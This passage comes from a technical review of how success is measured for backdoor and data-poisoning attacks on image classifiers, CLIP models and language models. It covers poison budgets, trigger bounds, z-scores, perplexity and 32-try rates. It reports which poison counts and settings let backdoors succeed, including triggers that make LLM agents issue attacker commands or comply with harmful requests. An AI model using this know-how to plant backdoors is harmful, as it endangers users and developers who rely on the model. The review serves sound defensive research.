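The poison budget strongly affects success rates. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, both attacks look ineffective, but with 500 and their published settings they succeed more than half the time. The success rate of SIG, the wave-pattern attack, rose from 0.36% to 92.5% between the same two tests. A comparison at 20 images mainly shows which attacks can work with very few poisoned images, as Checkerboard clearly can. It doesn't reliably show how dangerous the others are with a larger budget.

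Some re-tests gave results close to the original ones. Sleeper Agent with 50 images scored 29.11% when re-tested on new class pairs, close to the 24.71% in its original tests with the same patch size, bound and budget.

All three papers propose a new attack and compare it with older ones, so their researchers had more reason to tune their own method than to tune the others. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by using official code or published specifications for the older attacks, but a low score reported by a competitor is still weaker evidence than one from a neutral benchmark.

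### Two Sleeper Agent scores: 13.44% and 0.70%

Both scores are for CIFAR-10 models trained from scratch, with 25 and 20 poisoned images. Five fewer images can't plausibly explain such a large gap. But the bounds also differed, at 16/255 and 10/255, and the 2024 results show how much the bound affects the score.

With 50 poisoned images, tightening the bound from 16/255 to 12/255 cut the success rate from 29.11% to 13.58%, and tightening it further to 8/255 cut the rate to 6.91%. A bound of 10/255 would presumably give about 10%, a third of the original rate. If the same proportion holds with 25 images, the rate would fall from 13.44% at 16/255 to about 4.5% at 10/255. Halving the number of images from 50 to 25 cut the rate by slightly more than half, so using 20 images instead of 25 might cut it by another fifth, leaving a rate between 3% and 4%.

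By this rough estimate, the bound and the budget account for about 10 points of the 12.7-point difference between the two scores. The estimate assumes that the two effects multiply, and neither score has a published error bar.

The remaining 3 points could have several causes. Souri and colleagues averaged over ten random class pairs, while Yang and colleagues used a single pair, and Sleeper Agent's success varies greatly between runs with different pairs. The patch may also have been smaller or fainter. Because these changed together, the published results don't show which one mattered.

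Many of the images counted as successes in the 36.10% on CelebA-8 may be ordinary mistakes between two similar classes. Classes 0 and 1 differ only in whether the person is smiling, and the models misclassify about a fifth of clean faces overall. Testing a clean model on the same patched images would settle this, but the paper gives clean-model results only for the checkerboard pattern.

### Two Narcissus scores: 8.29% and 73.20%

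The two CelebA experiments both used 20 poisoned images, eight classes and a ResNet-18 victim, but their other settings differed greatly, so their scores don't directly contradict each other.

| | CelebA-8 | CelebA subset |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 162,770 | 800 |
| Poisoned share of the target class | 0.04% | 20% |
| Bound in training | 10/255 | 8/255 |
| Trigger strength at test | native | doubled |
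| Attacker's surrogate | ResNet-18, same architecture as the victim | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-100 |
| Success rate | 8.29% | 73.20% |

The bound can't explain the gap, since the higher score was achieved under the tighter bound. Strengthening the trigger at test time probably explains only part of it, because raising the strength to 1.5 times on CelebA-8 added less than one point. The obvious candidate is the poisoned share of the target class, which was about 460 times larger in the subset, but a large share is evidently not enough by itself. Narcissus scored only 6.93% on the CIFAR-10 subset, where the attacker also poisoned 20% of the target class and doubled the trigger.

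The trigger may also work without a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues optimise it to resemble the target class as a network sees it, so a clean model might also assign many images with a doubled trigger to that class. Xiang and colleagues don't report the trigger's success rate on a clean model, so it is uncertain whether even the 73.20% measures poisoning, and the published results don't establish a single cause for the gap.

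The same problem affects the original 85.81% on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues tested Narcissus on ImageNet-100 with a budget eight times larger as a percentage and got 10.25%. The lower result is not a failed replication, because the dataset, the image size, the number of training images and possibly the surrogate were different.

### One source class or all of them

Sleeper Agent is source-specific, so Yang and colleagues count only triggered images from the source class. Xiang and colleagues also poison for a single source class, but changed the code to count images from every class except the target.

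If the success rate is measured over all non-target classes, and the *k* classes are equally large, a trigger that works perfectly on its source class and nowhere else scores only 1/(*k* − 1). Multiplying a reported score by *k* − 1, with a cap of 100%, therefore gives the highest success rate the trigger could have had on its source class.

| Dataset | Classes | Maximum if only the source class responds | Reported score | Highest possible rate on the source class |
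|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | 10 | 11.1% | 10.41% | 94% |
| ImageNet-10 subset | 10 | 11.1% | 5.56% | 50% |
| CelebA subset | 8 | 14.3% | 7.23% | 51% |
| Pets | 37 | 2.8% | 1.68% | 60% |
| Caltech-101 | 102 | 1.0% | 0.13% | 13% |
| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 49% |

The 10.41% on the CIFAR-10 subset could therefore mean that Sleeper Agent worked on almost every image it was designed for, or that it failed completely. A model trained on only 1,000 images makes many mistakes, and if it were right half the time, evenly spread errors alone would put 5.6% of images in the target class. Xiang and colleagues conclude that most of the older attacks nearly fail in this setting, but their scores can't support that conclusion for Sleeper Agent.

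A 2026 workshop paper, *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, avoids the problem by leaving out the Lotus attack. Lotus is even narrower than a source-specific attack, because its trigger works only on certain subsets of the source class. Its success rates are therefore "not directly comparable" with those of all-to-one attacks, according to the paper's supplement.

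Leaving Lotus out is better than printing a number that readers will misinterpret, but it tells them nothing about how Lotus performs. Publishing the success rate for each source class would allow a fairer comparison, because readers could compare Sleeper Agent and Checkerboard on class 1. Yang and colleagues must already have Checkerboard's score for that class, since they calculated it to get their average.

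Even among all-to-one attacks, the choice of target can matter a lot when classes differ in size. In the same workshop paper, the clean-label backdoor poisons half of the target class on a version of CIFAR-10 with common and rare classes. When training corrected for the imbalance, the attack succeeded on 85.74% of images with a common target class, 93.59% with a medium-sized one, and 31.17% with a rare one. The attacker poisoned the same percentage of the target class each time, but half of a rare class is far fewer images.

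## Pretraining experiments: measuring success when few models can be trained

Schwarzschild and colleagues could train hundreds of victim models because each one took only about 4.5 hours to train from scratch on a graphics processor (GPU). Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, needed about 100 GPU-hours per model on their main dataset and 600 on a larger one. Language models can take far more computing to train. The amount is roughly proportional to the number of weights (parameters) times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore takes about 470 times as much computing to train as one with 600 million, and repeating that 100 times to get one precise success rate is infeasible.

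### Backdoors in image-text models

Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images instead of labelled ones. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for captions. Training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption similar. To classify a photograph, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

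The main dataset was Conceptual Captions, 3 million captioned images from the web. Carlini and Terzis pasted a 16×16 checkerboard in the upper left corner of 150, 300 or 1,500 images and gave them captions that mentioned the target class. The patch covers 0.51% of a 224×224 image. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack success rate was about 50%. (The paper gives the smallest budget as 0.0005%, but 150 images is 0.005%.)

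They trained 32 models from scratch for each of the three budgets, which took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. If each model counts as one success or failure, a rate of 50% still has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Their test of attacks without a trigger took less compute because one model can hold several such attacks at once, while each backdoor requires a separate model.

*CleanCLIP* (2023) later trained similar models from scratch on two GPUs instead of eight, with 1,500 poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports a 96.9% success rate for a patch at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, almost twice the 2021 figure. Differences in the training recipe, the patch or the number of poisoned images could explain the gap.

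### The backdoor z-score

To compare more settings with fewer models, Carlini and Terzis stopped counting successes and measured how similar the patch makes the embeddings of different images. Write *f(x)* for the embedding of image *x* and ⟨ , ⟩ for the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. As before, *T(x)* is the image with the trigger. Over random pairs of images *u* and *v*,

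$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\langle f(T(u)),f(T(v))\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

Suppose three images form three pairs, with similarities of −0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.15. Adding the patch raises the similarities to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and their mean to 0.70. The z-score is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.15 = 4, so the patch makes unrelated images far more alike than they normally are.

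The published definition of the z-score divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which must be a mistake. Carlini and Terzis report an average similarity of 0.78 with the patch and 0.1 without it, and call the gap five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would give a z-score of about 37.

Researchers learn more from each model's z-score than from whether the attack on it succeeded. Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 40% and 60%, and researchers test each on eight models, with one yes-or-no result per model. The standard error of the difference is about 24 points, which is larger than the 20-point difference between the attacks. By contrast, the z-scores of the largest models in one of Carlini and Terzis's tests all lay between 5.1 and 5.9. With eight models, the standard error of their average can't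 be more than about 0.15, so a weaker attack with an average of 2.5 would be easy to distinguish.

The z-score measures attack success only indirectly, although Carlini and Terzis call it a direct measure. They show that two images with similar embeddings are more likely to get the same label, but the formula doesn't include the target class, so patched images could have similar embeddings without being classified as the target. At 0.01% poisoning, a z-score of about 5 corresponded to a success rate of only about 50%. The z-score is a good way to compare versions of one attack, but a success rate is still needed to know what the attacker gains.

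### Patch size, placement and dataset size

Carlini and Terzis tested patch sizes with 75 poisoned images, using eight models per setting. A 2×2 patch didn't work, a 4×4 patch began to work, and a 16×16 patch did significantly better. Larger patches brought no clear improvement, and the effect may have declined at 32×32, which is 2% of the image. This resembles the plateau in the driving experiments. But part of any rise could come from the patch itself rather than the poisoning, because two images that share a large patch have more identical pixels. The z-score doesn't remove this effect, because it compares patched images with unpatched ones in the same model, but testing the same patches on a clean model would.

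The best patch placement depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75, a patch always placed in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while patches at random positions gave almost zero. With more than 300, random positions worked much better than the fixed corner.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. With 300 poisoned images, the z-score hardly changed between 50,000 and 3 million training images, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the z-score stayed high up to a million training images and then dropped. The number of poisoned images mattered more than the percentage, provided there were enough of them.

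Small models were less predictable. A model with 5 million parameters had a z-score of 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others.

### 250 documents in language models of different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the idea of a fixed poison count on language models. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they used 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

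The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The last two columns below are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
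| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If *pᵢ* is the probability given to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

The experiments compared the perplexity of what each model wrote for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. For scale, text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it had a probability of 1/20. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

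Like the z-score, perplexity is not a success rate. An average rise of 200 could mean a similar rise on every prompt, or a rise of 2,000 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. But perplexity gives a graded result for each model, and researchers can track it during training without first turning the model into a chatbot.

With only three seeds per setting, three successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 63%. But the 250-document attack worked in all eight combinations of model and data size. If these share one failure rate, 24 successes in 24 runs put it below about 12%. The evidence that a constant number of documents is enough therefore comes more from the pattern across settings than from the repeats within each.

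The main comparison can't separate the effects of model size and data size, because both grow together. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, which would offset the additional clean text. The extra runs at half and double the data help separate them, but cover only a fourfold range and the two smaller model sizes.

### Cheaper tests by resumed training and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, so they could report an ordinary success rate. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

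The number of poisoned examples needed was not always 250, however. One test used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack became strong after four batches, or about 4,100 examples. This doesn't contradict the first result, because the behaviour was different and packing poison into a few batches is inefficient. But it does show that the figure of 250 is specific to one attack and one training procedure.

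Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, and it gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. They ran five experiments per setting, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

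The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a far larger effect than a hundredfold change in clean data. Reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A paper that reports only the poison count therefore leaves out a setting that strongly affects that count.

### What a constant count means for percentages

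If an attack needs *k* poisoned documents whatever the size of the training set, then in a set of *N* documents it needs a share of

$$\rho=\frac{k}{N}$$

This share halves whenever the training set doubles, whereas a fixed percentage gives the attacker more documents as the dataset grows. At 0.1%, the largest model in the table would see 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, and more than 600 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. Success at 0.1% on a large model is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could succeed with only a few hundred documents, and failure at a tiny percentage on a small model may only mean that there were too few poisoned documents.

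The percentage of training data that is poisoned is still a suitable measure for some questions. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how poison damages a language model's performance on clean text, but didn't measure backdoor success. They found that the relative rise in perplexity follows a power law in that percentage.

### Challenges from 2026

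The main challenge to the constant count comes from a harder attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands. The attack succeeds if the agent issues the attacker's command. The trigger was either a rare string or an ordinary file path containing a company's name. Each result comes from a single run.

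| Parameters | Training tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 250 | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 250 | 0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | file path | 250 | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% |

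With 250 documents, the attack failed at every model size, and with 50,000 the results varied widely between models. This isn't a failed replication of Souly and colleagues' result, because they measured a simpler behaviour before any such second stage. In their own tests, later training on examples of the correct behaviour cut the attack's success rate on Pythia almost to zero. Anthropic, which took part in that study, also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

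The amount of text in 250 documents also differs between the two studies. The percentages Hu and colleagues give imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 of theirs contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiments.

The 20.8% also calls for caution because success rates can vary widely between seeds. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens and trained three models per setting, success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% with the rare string and from 24.4% to 83.5% with the file path. A single run therefore can't show how success depends on model size or document count.

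Success "in 32 tries" means that at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt contained the command. With the file path, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter models at 0.1% poisoning succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries, but in only 50.9% of single attempts. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of them. Either measure can be reasonable, but comparing one paper's 32-try score with another's single-try score greatly overrates the first attack.

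In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) also challenge the use of percentages, by showing that an attack can become much stronger when the poisoned share of the data falls. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model that had been instructed to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, whose prompts contained other names or none, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The added lists had reduced the poisoned share from 100% to about 5%.

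Their explanation is that clean examples provide contrast. If every training example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the hidden behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. The effect also appeared in a small handwritten-digit classifier, with a white corner patch as the trigger. Adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. These are fine-tuning experiments, and the attacks still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the results show that clean data doesn't always weaken an attack.

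A model may not train on every document an attacker plants, because some may be lost during crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows poisoned content from web pages through both steps. All 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments reached the model, so a real attacker might have to plant more.

### What carries over from images to text

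The poison budget for text needs to include the same three figures as for images (the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training set and the size of that set), plus the length of the documents. A single rule may not hold for every attack, since in the 2021 benchmark on images, poisoning a constant 1% of the training set made some attacks stronger and others weaker as the dataset grew. How the victim model is trained matters as much for text as for images. Researchers also have to choose when to measure, because later training can remove a backdoor that worked at the end of pretraining. Repeating the experiment still requires training new models rather than testing the same model on more prompts.

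Patch area has no real counterpart in text prompts, because adding a trigger phrase doesn't hide any of the other words the way a patch hides part of a picture. The phrase's length matters less obviously than its rarity, since a phrase common in ordinary text would set off the backdoor by accident. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested their language-switching models on phrases that resembled the trigger, to check that only the real one worked.

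Class pairs don't carry over either, because a model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes. The nearest equivalent is a type of prompt paired with a behaviour the attacker chooses, such as a request for a shell command paired with the attacker's own command. Researchers can't list all such pairs and average over them, as they can with the 90 class pairs of CIFAR-10, so the success rate of attacks that make a model produce gibberish can't be used to estimate the success rate of attacks that make it produce harmful commands.
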